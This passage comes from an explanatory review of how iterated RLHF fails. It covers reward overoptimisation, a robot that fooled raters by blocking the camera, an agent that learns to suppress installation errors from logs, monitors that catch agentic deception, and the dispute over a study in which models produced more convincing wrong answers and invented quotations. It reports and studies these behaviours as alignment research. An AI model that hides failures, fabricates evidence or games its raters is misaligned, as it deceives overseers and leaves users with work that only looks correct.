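The policy's starting point in each round mattered more. Policies carried over from the previous round began the next one already overoptimised, with less varied outputs, and did not recover. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from an intermediate point gave steady improvement on average but couldn't fix the worst runs. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable method, though it discards what the policy had learned and limits how much it can improve.

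These results don't support the more optimistic reading of Gao and colleagues' formula. Distances add up across rounds only if each policy continues from the last, and that method did worst. The test wasn't fair, though, because every round ran for its full 6,000 steps and could go well past its peak. Stopping each round early might have produced more of the predicted gain.

### The policy's influence on its next reward model

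Gauthier and colleagues model iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, because its outputs become training data for the reward model, which is the follower. A leader that can predict the follower's response will choose a different move from one that treats the follower's behaviour as fixed.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reverses the roles, making the designer of the reward model the leader and the policy the follower. It treats reward hacking as the follower exploiting a badly chosen commitment. Each order describes half of the cycle. Making the policy the leader lets researchers calculate how its outputs change the next reward model.

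Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the usual objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty. Let φ*(θ) be the reward model that results from retraining on the outputs of policy θ. By the chain rule, the full effect of a small change in the policy is

total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which gives the direction that increases the reward with the reward model held fixed. The second, the parameter-steering term, captures how a change in the policy changes the training data, which changes the next reward model and therefore the reward. Standard iterated RLHF uses only the first term, so each policy update does not account for the retraining that follows.

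The second term can also be written as an adjustment to the reward of each output. The policy then behaves as if it were maximising an effective reward:

effective reward = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

Here I(x, y) is the output's influence, the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if the output counted slightly more in training. The vector g is the direction that would most increase the average reward of the policy's current outputs. Their inner product is positive if training on the output would raise the policy's future reward, and negative if it would lower it.

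When the policy finds an output that the reward model badly overrates, an accurate label will lower that output's score, and probably the scores of similar outputs, so the inner product is negative. The ordinary gradient includes only the high current score. The policy can then keep moving into areas that the reward model overrates while the resulting data fail to correct the reward model, which Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse.

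### Foresighted policy optimisation

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, puts the missing term back. The exact version requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model, which is impractical for a large network. Gauthier and colleagues therefore replace the matrix with the simplest possible one, look only at how training on an output affects that output's own score, and use the current reward model in place of the retrained one. If the reward model learns by minimising squared error, this leaves

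correction = −(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

where r is the proxy reward, U is true quality, and ‖∇r‖² is the squared length of the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. The last factor measures how far one training step on the output moves its score. A step of size η changes the parameters by −η(r − U)∇r, and so changes the score by −η(r − U)‖∇r‖². The correction is thus the change that the next label would cause, apart from the step size.

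Take an honest output, an exploit and a good output that the reward model underrates:

| Output | Proxy reward r | True quality U | Squared norm | Correction | Score at weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Exploit | 8 | 3 | 2 | −10 | 5.0 |
| Underrated | 5 | 7 | 2 | +4 | 6.2 |

Ordinary RLHF favours the exploit, which scores 8 against 6 for the honest output. At a weight of 0.3, the exploit loses 3 points and falls to 5, while the underrated output moves from last place to first. Any weight above 0.2 puts the exploit below the honest output. But if the exploit's squared norm were 0.5, its correction before weighting would be only −2.5, and at a weight of 0.3 it would still win with 7.25, because the penalty is weak where the reward model is slow to learn from a label.

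A bigger difficulty is that the formula contains U. A developer who knew the true quality of every candidate could simply pick the best one. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose a second version, called lookahead, which replaces the correction with the recent change in the output's score:

correction = newest reward model's score − previous reward model's score

If retraining has just lowered an output's score, the reward model was probably overrating that output and may still be overrating it. Strictly, this reasoning holds only for outputs the reward model has just trained on, but the method also applies it to new outputs. Once the reward model stops changing, the correction is zero for every output, even if the scores are wrong.

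The theory also assumes that each dataset has a single best reward model, with a loss that curves upwards in every direction around it. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, and in a small simulated environment it failed at all 81 points the researchers checked. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full-matrix version, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956.

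### The language-model test

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short replies and trained on the highest-scoring one. A frozen copy of the starting model supplied the preference labels. The trained policies then answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and an AI judge compared their answers.

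| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true quality, against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead, against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction using true quality, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first result is large, but the comparison is uneven. The corrected method queried the label source about all eight candidates before choosing one, whereas standard RLHF got a label only for the reply it had already chosen. Some of the advantage may come from this extra information. A useful baseline would have been a policy that chose the candidate with the highest true quality.

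The definition of true quality was based on how predictable each reply was under the frozen starting model. A method that uses this measure to choose replies will tend to stay close to the starting model, much as a KL penalty would. Without the starting model's own results on the same questions, it is hard to tell whether the corrected policy became more truthful or just changed less.

Lookahead had no such access, so its 54.6% is the fairer test of the idea, but the evidence is thin. The reported p-value of 0.029 is from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. Each method also had only one training run, so neither p-value accounts for variation between runs. The mechanism seems to work roughly as intended. In a check against the true labels, lookahead was right about 93% of the time about whether the reward model was overrating or underrating a reply, and it changed which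 reply was chosen in 224 of the 500 rounds.

Apart from the AI judge, the experiment ran on a laptop. Replies in training were at most 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and training updated only the final layer of the reward model. The researchers call it a proof of concept. The experiment compares finished policies, so it doesn't show whether quality under standard RLHF rose and then collapsed. The evidence for collapse comes from simulations in which an output is a list of numbers.

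### Why honest labels can leave an error in place

If the labels are honest, retraining should lower the score of any exploit that the policy produces. Gauthier and colleagues' first explanation for why exploitation continues is that retraining may well correct the error, but by then the policy has moved on to another area where the reward model has little data. This explains how the policy can stay ahead of the corrections for a while, but it can do so indefinitely only if the reward model also keeps making new errors or forgets earlier corrections.

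Their main simulation allowed both. Outputs were points in ten dimensions, and true quality had a single peak. The reward model, a small neural network with two layers of 32 units, received five new labelled outputs per round for 4,000 rounds but trained only on the latest 50. Standard RLHF first approached the peak and then drifted away.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time, with five random seeds for each setting. A reward model with two layers of 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, even with the same small memory. Increasing the memory from 1 output to 500 didn't reliably help. Standard RLHF with the original small network approached the best output when it kept every past output, about 20,000 by the end.

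The last result shows that the small network could guide the policy well enough when it had all the data. Its limited capacity did harm when combined with forgetting. To fit the latest 50 outputs, a small network probably has to change its scores for other outputs, and no old labels remain to hold those scores in place. Even 500 outputs cover only the last 100 rounds, when the policy was producing much the same thing each time.

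Narrow data can cause problems even without forgetting. Gauthier and colleagues prove this for a simple reward model that scores an output by a weighted sum of its coordinates. As an invented two-dimensional illustration, suppose true quality is 10 at the point (3, 0) and falls with distance from it, as 10·e^(−0.3·distance²). The policy picks the output that maximises the score minus 0.1 times the output's squared distance from the origin, a term that stands in for the KL penalty. It therefore always picks the output equal to five times the weight vector.

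Each label moves the weights along the direction of the policy's latest output. That output already points in the same direction as the weights, so the label can lengthen or shorten the weight vector but can't turn it. If the weights start out small and point towards (4, 3), every later output lies on the line through the origin and (4, 3), which doesn't pass through the best point. With small training steps, the process settles near (2.8, 2.1). True quality there equals the reward model's score, at about 2.5, so further labels don't change the weights, even though a far better output exists.

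This end point is performatively stable, a property that Wolf and colleagues discuss. If a reward model is performatively stable, optimising against it and then retraining gives the same reward model back. It is accurate about the outputs of the policy optimised against it, but it can be wrong about all others. Wolf and colleagues also point out that iterated RLHF may never reach such a state, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy.

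The example is also a hard case for lookahead. When the weights stop changing, the lookahead correction is zero everywhere, so it can't move the policy off the line. The version that uses true quality can still move it, because it contains information about outputs that nobody has labelled. Gauthier and colleagues used this version in their simulations, so its success doesn't show that developers could get the same result from ordinary labels.

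A more practical response to narrow data is to choose more carefully which outputs people rate. Asghari and colleagues had the policy write 16 replies to each prompt, scored them with 100 small reward networks, and requested a label for the pair the networks disagreed on most. Combined with continuous updates, this method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of 200,000 labels collected up front.

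Much of the disagreement between the two main studies comes from differences in how they ran the cycle:

| | Wolf and colleagues, best method | Wolf and colleagues, worst method | Gauthier and colleagues, main simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Policy's starting point | Supervised model | Last policy | Last policy |
| Reward model's data | All rounds | Sample of all rounds | Latest 50 outputs |
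| Reward model | New each round | New each round | Continues from the last |
| Result | Gold score rises, then levels off | Average gold score not above zero in rounds 3 and 4 | Policy drifts away from the best output |

Wolf and colleagues' worst method also continued from the last policy, and it failed too. When Gauthier and colleagues kept all the data, standard RLHF did well, as it had for Wolf and colleagues, so the two studies agree on memory.

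The reward model's capacity explains less of the collapse. Wolf and colleagues' smaller proxies had one hundredth as many parameters as the gold model, and repeated rounds still helped, so collapse isn't inevitable when a reward model can't fully reproduce the rater's judgments. The ablations come from a ten-dimensional simulation and didn't test restarting the policy, so they don't settle what happens in large language models. Four rounds may also be too few to reveal a slow drift.

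In the language-model test, the reward model trained only on new labels, could change only its final layer, and was never restarted, all of which were associated with collapse in the simulation. Gauthier and colleagues didn't test standard RLHF with all past labels kept, so it is unknown whether their correction would improve on a well-run cycle. Developers have stronger evidence for keeping old labels and restarting the policy, neither of which requires knowing true quality.

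### If the raters' judgments got worse

In both studies, a frozen model supplies the labels, so an output would get the same judgment in the last round as in the first. Human raters, however, may find later rounds harder. In Bai and colleagues' project, the final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons from the early models, 70% from best-of-n and 67% from the newest policies. The researchers attributed the decline to better outputs being harder to tell apart. The labels were not necessarily wrong, but a misleading output can win more easily when raters struggle to tell outputs apart.

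In practice, U in the correction formula would have to be a human rating. If the exploit misleads raters into giving it an 8, the same as its proxy reward, the correction is zero and the exploit outscores the honest output 8 to 6. If they give it a 9, the correction raises its score to 8.6. Foresighted optimisation would then steer the policy towards outputs whose ratings train the next reward model to overrate them.

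## The simulated robot hand and raters who see only part of the work

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. People judged video clips of its attempts, and training favoured the behaviour they preferred. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object without holding it. Raters rewarded this because it looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

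The training method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* doesn't discuss the grasping task, but it describes how raters worked on other tasks. They compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, took three to five seconds over each pair, and were told to judge only what they saw in the clip. In a flat video, a hand in front of a ball can look just like a hand around it. A rater who judged the grasping robot by the clip had good reason to approve, and more raters watching the same video would probably have agreed.

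OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge, and reports that this dealt with the problem. It gives no figures for how often the trick occurred before or after. The fix changed what the raters saw but not the learning method, so someone had to notice the trick first.

Christiano and colleagues had already dealt with things that raters couldn't see. They removed a penalty on large joint forces from the standard reward for their simulated robots because the forces don't show up on video. In a balancing task where the pendulum could drift off the screen, they told raters to prefer a clip with the pendulum upright to one where it was out of view. That instruction told raters how to score what they couldn't see, which can determine what the policy learns.

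### What RLHF maximises under partial observability

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a theory of this kind of failure. Under partial observability, the policy has access to everything that happens in a run, but the rater sees only part of it, such as a video or a log file. The rater fills the gap with a belief, which gives a probability to each run that could have produced what they saw. Their score for it is an average over those runs:

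apparent score of o = sum over all s of B(s | o) · G(s)

Here o is what the rater sees, s is a possible run, B(s | o) is the probability the rater assigns to that run, and G(s) is the run's true quality. The rater chooses between two observations according to the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to their apparent scores. A standard reward model treats these choices as judgments of the runs themselves. RLHF therefore maximises the average apparent score, provided that comparisons are unlimited and a given run always looks the same to the rater.

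These assumptions favour RLHF. The raters never tire and average over their beliefs perfectly, and the reward model has as much data as it needs. Any remaining failure comes from the difference between what happened and what the rater believes happened.

For any policy, overestimation is the average amount by which the rater overrates its runs, and underestimation the average amount by which the rater underrates them. It follows that

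average apparent score = average true quality + overestimation − underestimation

If the policy that RLHF prefers is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not have the highest apparent score, then the RLHF policy has a higher apparent score but lower true quality than the best policy. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation, because the policy makes its results look better than they are. They call the decrease in underestimation overjustification, because the policy gives up some true quality to make a better impression.

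Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrated both in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, using the example of a child who has to clean the house but wants to go out and play. The child commits deceptive inflation by sweeping the dirt under the couch, and overjustification by carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it, even though this takes longer and blocks the television.

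Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. If an assistant reports a failed booking as a success and gets a better rating for it, that is deceptive inflation, whatever the reason for the false report.

The proof is little more than the equation above, so developers can't use it to estimate how often RLHF goes wrong. It does show what form any failure must take, and Emmons suspects that the same holds for any method that maximises how good people believe the results are. The theory also leaves out harm that appears only after the interaction has ended, as *RLHS* (2025) points out.

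### An installation error, shown or hidden

Lang and colleagues' main example is an agent that has installed a graphics driver and could now install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. The rater reads only the log. The agent can stop, try to install CUDA with any errors logged, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. A successful installation always appears in the log, but a suppressed failure leaves the same log as stopping.

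A success is worth 11, stopping is worth 1, and a visible failure is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −5 because the rater dislikes concealment. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and a rater who finds no mention of CUDA in the log thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or hidden a failure. The rater then gives such a log a score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

- **Showing errors** is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. The rater sees what happened, so the apparent score is also 3.5.
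- **Hiding errors** is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. But the rater gives each failure the silent log's score of −2, so the apparent score is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5.

RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors, although showing them is better by half a point. This is deceptive inflation, because raters overestimate the resulting policy by 1.5 points and don't overestimate the honest policy at all.

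More suspicion would help here. If h is the rater's probability that a silent log conceals a failure, the log scores 1 − 6h, while a visible error scores −4. Hiding an error therefore scores better until h reaches 5/6, or about 83%. But such suspicion is hard to sustain, because once it has trained the agent to show its errors, silent logs no longer conceal failures, and a rater who notices this will become less suspicious. Emmons and Filan discuss choosing the belief strategically, which would mean keeping raters more suspicious than the evidence warrants. The pendulum instruction from 2017 worked a little like this.

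A rater's suspicion also causes problems when stopping is the right choice. In the table's second case, the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

| Agent's choice | True quality, first case | Apparent score, first case | True quality, second case | Apparent score, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
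| Try, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the second case the agent should stop, but stopping leaves a silent log, which a suspicious rater scores at −4.4. The rater scores even a visible failure higher, so RLHF trains the agent to make an open attempt that will probably fail. This is overjustification, and it lowers true quality by 3.5 points.

No amount of suspicion from raters solves the second case. An agent that hides its errors produces either a visible success or the same silent log as an agent that stopped, so hiding always looks better to raters than stopping. Standard RLHF therefore can't train the agent to stop when its chance of success is above zero but below one third, which is too low to justify an attempt.

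Filan objects that overjustification may not be so bad, since a developer worried about hidden failures might want an agent that makes an effort to show what it did. Emmons agrees with much of this and calls the loss a tax on caution.

Lang and colleagues checked the example by training reward functions on a simulated rater's choices. When the chance of success was 50%, the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the point the theory predicted. The environments have only a few states, so the match confirms the algebra but doesn't show that large language models behave this way.

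### When modelling the rater's beliefs helps

A developer who knows what raters believe can sometimes work out the true reward from their ratings. Emmons's simplest case is a rater whose screen swaps red and blue. The rater appears to prefer blue, but anyone who knows about the swap can tell that they prefer red.

Lang and colleagues give a less obvious case in which an agent can try to install NumPy, a Python library. A successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on verbose logging, which produces long output that the rater dislikes. A quiet success is worth 6, a verbose success 5, skipping the installation 1, and a failure, which always appears in the log, 0. Half of all attempts succeed. If the rater thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success and a 90% chance of meaning the agent skipped the installation, the rater scores it 0.1 × 6 + 0.9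 × 1 = 1.5. Standard RLHF then selects verbose logging, whose apparent and true values both average 2.5, although a quiet attempt is worth 3 on average.

A developer who knows about the 10% can reverse the calculation. A run's value is the sum of the values of the states it passes through, so the value of skipping follows from runs with unambiguous logs. The value of a quiet success is then the only unknown:

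(1.5 − 0.9 × 1) ÷ 0.1 = 6

With this value restored, the agent makes the quiet attempt, which is the best policy.

The calculation needs an accurate estimate of the rater's belief. Lang and colleagues prove that, where the ratings do determine the true values, small enough errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the result. But a small error can still change the policy. If the developer assumes 13% instead of 10%, the calculated value of a quiet success is about 4.8, which is less than the 5 for a verbose success, so the agent goes back to verbose logging.

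In the CUDA example, even perfect knowledge of the rater's belief isn't enough to determine the true values. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that suppresses errors, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, a value of 1 for success without the command and 21 for success with it fits the ratings as well as the true value of 11 for each. Those incorrect values would train the agent to hide errors, and further comparisons of the same logs can't rule them out.

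More generally, ratings determine the true reward when they cover enough different mixtures of outcomes. If the rater always gives two outcomes the same relative odds, whatever the log shows, the value of each cannot be worked out from the ratings. Lang and colleagues call the part of the reward that the ratings leave undetermined the ambiguity. They tested a learner that knew the rater's beliefs in four settings where standard RLHF failed. It found the best policy in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because the ratings did not determine which policy was best. In the fourth setting, the first CUDA case above, the learner still hid errors.

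Real raters don't assign probabilities to whole runs of a computer, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If the developer knows that the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, the developer can interpret the approval as favouring the grasp rather than the hand's position in front of the camera. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs across all observations linearly span every combination of features that can occur.

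Lang and Forré also extend the problem to raters who see everything but can't evaluate it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof beyond their ability. To avoid listing the rater's features by hand, they suggest approximating them with the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that belief models need hand-specified belief states, which don't carry over to open-ended tasks.

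### The cost of showing raters more

A few white lines were enough to give raters a better view of the robot hand. For agents that use software on someone's behalf, Emmons says developers must build tools for inspecting what the agent did, and raters must spend time using them.

The median task in the *AgentHorizon* benchmark (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) has 121 steps, which gives an idea of the time involved. Annotators recorded themselves doing pairs of computer tasks whose instructions differed slightly. Swapping the instructions within a pair gave recordings of competent work that didn't do what the instruction asked. In one, the logo has a pentagon instead of the requested triangle, but the later recolouring and export go as planned, so the result looks finished.

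Human reviewers needed 212.5 hours to check 850 of the mismatched recordings, or 15 minutes each. Christiano and colleagues had collected about 5,000 comparisons in roughly five hours. If reviewers spent 15 minutes on each of the two runs in a comparison, 5,000 comparisons would take about 2,500 hours.

Even a full recording doesn't always show whether a task succeeded. Lù and colleagues had 850 recordings paired with their original instructions, all of which should have counted as successes, but they dropped 327 because they couldn't resolve reviewers' concerns.

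Developers increasingly use AI judges for such runs, partly because human review is expensive. On the harder part of the benchmark, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, wrongly accepted 10% of the mismatched runs and wrongly rejected 28% of the good ones. Although Qwen 3.6 35B, a smaller model, received the whole run at once, it often missed the step that mattered, accepting 56% of the mismatched runs along with 95% of the good ones.

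A program can sometimes check results that a judge can't see. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic evaluators with human verdicts on 120 runs. A program that inspected the state of the applications afterwards agreed with the humans on 113 runs, while an AI judge that had to infer the outcome from partial evidence agreed on 95. The humans may have missed things too, so agreement with them is an imperfect standard. A developer also has to specify in advance what a correct result looks like for the program to check it, and people often use human feedback because they can't do that.

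Li and colleagues instead train a second model, the monitor, to read the whole run and report any deception. A fixed verifier checks each report against the record. It rewards the monitor for correct accusations, penalises it for false accusations and missed deception, and subtracts points from the agent for confirmed deception. In the first CUDA case, the agent would score higher by showing errors than by hiding them if the monitor caught every hidden failure and the penalty for each was more than 2 points. Li and colleagues prove that this method leads to honest behaviour if the verifier's errors are small enough and the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by deceiving.

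In tests with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method raised the rate of tasks completed without deception by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task, compared with the strongest alternatives. The gains persisted when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent. But the monitor can only detect deception that shows in the record, so it would have needed a depth measurement or a second camera angle to detect the robot hand's. The method also doesn't address overjustification. In the second CUDA case, the winning policy hides nothing, so there is no deception to penalise, and the agent still attempts an installation it should have skipped.

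## The disputed experiment on models that mislead their raters

Raters who have all the evidence can still go wrong if they have too little time to check it, and RLHF may then reward wrong outputs that pass a quick check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They found that training made wrong outputs more convincing without making the outputs more accurate. (This is a different group from Wen, Lou and colleagues, who studied the accuracy of reward models.)

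Researchers often cite the result as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found faults in the training code that they think explain much of the effect.

The dispute depends on a distinction Wen and colleagues drew themselves between intended and unintended sophistry. Sophistry is intended when researchers deliberately induce misleading behaviour with special prompts, training data or rewards. It is unintended when a model becomes better at making wrong outputs look right although nobody designed the training to do this. Wen and colleagues presented their result as unintended sophistry from a standard RLHF process.

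### The tasks, the raters and the rewards

Both tasks had an answer key. The first used QuALITY, a reading test with passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Each question offered the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy chose one and wrote an argument for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test.

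Thirty-five freelancers from Upwork judged the reading answers. They were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and had three minutes per answer, with access to the passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had first hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, then dismissed 10 from each group for reasons such as poor accuracy, carelessness or cheating. The remaining raters were probably harder to fool than typical crowdworkers.

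Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Programmers' pay also depended on how confident they said they were. At full confidence they earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong, and at 75% confidence they earned $4 or $2. An "unsure" verdict earned $2. Full confidence therefore paid more on average than 75% confidence for any programmer with more than a one-in-six chance of being right. Wen and colleagues had wanted to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

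Each policy trained against a proxy for these ratings. The reading task used two reward models. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers and arguments, which an earlier study of AI debate had collected without a time limit. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models.

For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters with a rule. Because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the rule gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests in APPS, and 0 otherwise. The rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between raters. The full set of tests correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

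The policies were Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, both small models with about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first trained them on examples of good answers and then optimised them with PPO.

### Approval rose but accuracy barely moved

The raters judged outputs from the starting model and the trained policy on 250 questions per task. They didn't know which model had produced each output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

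| Training reward | Rise in approval | Rater error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three settings. The false positive rate covers only questions that both the starting model and the trained policy got wrong, because training could otherwise have changed the rate by changing which questions the policy got wrong. An "unsure" verdict counted as disapproval, so some of the increase in this rate may come from raters who moved from "unsure" to approval.

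With the task-specific reward, raters' error rate ended up above 50%, and false approvals explain only part of this. If about half the answers were wrong, a false positive rate of 65% would produce an error rate of about 33%. The other 25 points or so must have come from correct answers that raters rejected or were unsure about. This estimate is rough because the false positive rate and the overall error rate come from different sets of questions, but it suggests that the trained policy's arguments made both right and wrong answers harder to recognise.

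Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters can't account for the increase. The average increase was statistically significant in all three settings, though only just in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten raters. These tests treat each trained policy as fixed, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if training were repeated.

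Wen and colleagues also checked whether the raters had tried less hard with the trained policy. Programmers spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, which is reasonable evidence that they didn't try less hard. The evidence is weaker for the readers, who used the full three minutes for both models. They didn't give up early, but we can't tell from their times how carefully they read.

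A further experiment with 160 of the questions used true correctness as the training reward instead of a proxy. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased far less than it had with the proxies. Most of the increase seen with the proxies therefore depended on what the reward measured, rather than on reinforcement learning by itself.

### How wrong outputs got past the raters

Wen and colleagues used the raters' explanations of their verdicts to work out what had changed. On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the trained policy's was more convincing than the starting model's, which was often irrelevant or made no sense. For a question about open-access publishing, the trained policy supported the wrong answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. In other cases it picked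 real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so even a rater who looked them up could be misled.

The trained policy's arguments were also more consistent. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made mistakes easy for raters to spot. After training, these contradictions became rarer, and the remaining reasoning errors were subtler.

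In the programming task, raters usually wrote three to five tests, and the trained policy's wrong programs often passed them all. In one case, its program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the rater's first test. A reward based on the two easiest tests would produce programs like the trained policy's, which handle simple inputs but fail on harder ones.

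The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters found them harder to read and relied more on tests. They contained fewer obvious errors, such as reading past the end of a list, which raters had learned to look for first. Removing such an error improves the program, but it also removes a clue that the rest of the program may be wrong.

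Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier trained on the policy's internal activations. Similar probes had detected bad code almost perfectly in a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a trigger. On the RLHF-trained policy, the probe did little better than chance. This may be because the sleeper agent has a distinct internal state when it sabotages code, while a policy that has only learned a convincing style may have no internal sign that a particular output is wrong.

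### The missing stories

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the experiment. When they reran the training with the general reward model, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model already chose B for 88.5% of the questions.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to the inputs. The code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, although passages averaged about 5,000. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. In roughly 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o's answer was no. It was a fairly competent judge, since it answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

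The reward models had even less information, because they were given only the question, two possible answers and the policy's argument, not the story. They couldn't check whether a quotation was invented or which answer the story supported. They could still reward an argument for sounding right, and a policy that usually couldn't find the answer could improve little besides how right its arguments sounded.

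Chandna and colleagues write that the paper doesn't mention these features, which is nearly right. An appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy did get a shortened version. Readers couldn't have worked out from the list what each model saw, or that the passage had been shortened.

The programming task had a milder form of the problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

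### What happened when the critics fixed the training

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both the policy and the reward model the full text of the story. Llama 2 can't process inputs that long, so they switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and asked the policy to reason before it answered, whereas the original experiment had asked for the answer first. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance for two options, to 72%. The proxy reward also rose, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

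This shows that the original failure isn't inevitable, but not which change prevented it. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the full stories clearly mattered for learning to answer correctly. Yet the reward hacking did not return, even though the faults that supposedly caused it were back. That contradicts their claim that the reward hacking in the original simulation was "entirely due" to the missing information. The newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference.

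They counted a policy as reward hacking only if its proxy reward rose and its accuracy fell. They would therefore not have counted a policy that gained proxy reward while its accuracy stayed at chance, although its answers would have been no better.

The new instructions may also have made the repaired experiment easier than ordinary RLHF in one respect, whereas the original was harder. The instructions describe a system that checks quotations against the story and labels the genuine ones for the reward model. This counters the invented quotations that fooled raters in the original study, and many reward models have no such help.

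The rerun covered one of the three settings, and a limited computing budget kept Chandna and colleagues from testing the changes separately. Most importantly, they collected no human ratings, and nobody has measured how often raters accept the new policy's wrong answers. If raters still accepted 70% of them, as in the original study, then with 28% of answers wrong, about 20% of all answers would be both wrong and accepted, compared with roughly 35% after the original training and 22% before it. Approval would then be a more reliable sign of correctness overall, even though each wrong answer was as convincing as before.

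### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long article either, so a reward model that doesn't see the passage is a fair imitation of weak human supervision. The lead author also told Chandna and colleagues that judges in the earlier debate study hadn't seen the full text of the story. They defended the shortened inputs by saying that common training software also shortens them and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. Wen and colleagues added that they had never prompted or explicitly rewarded the policy for deceiving people, and that using an exploitable reward doesn't mean intending to produce deception.

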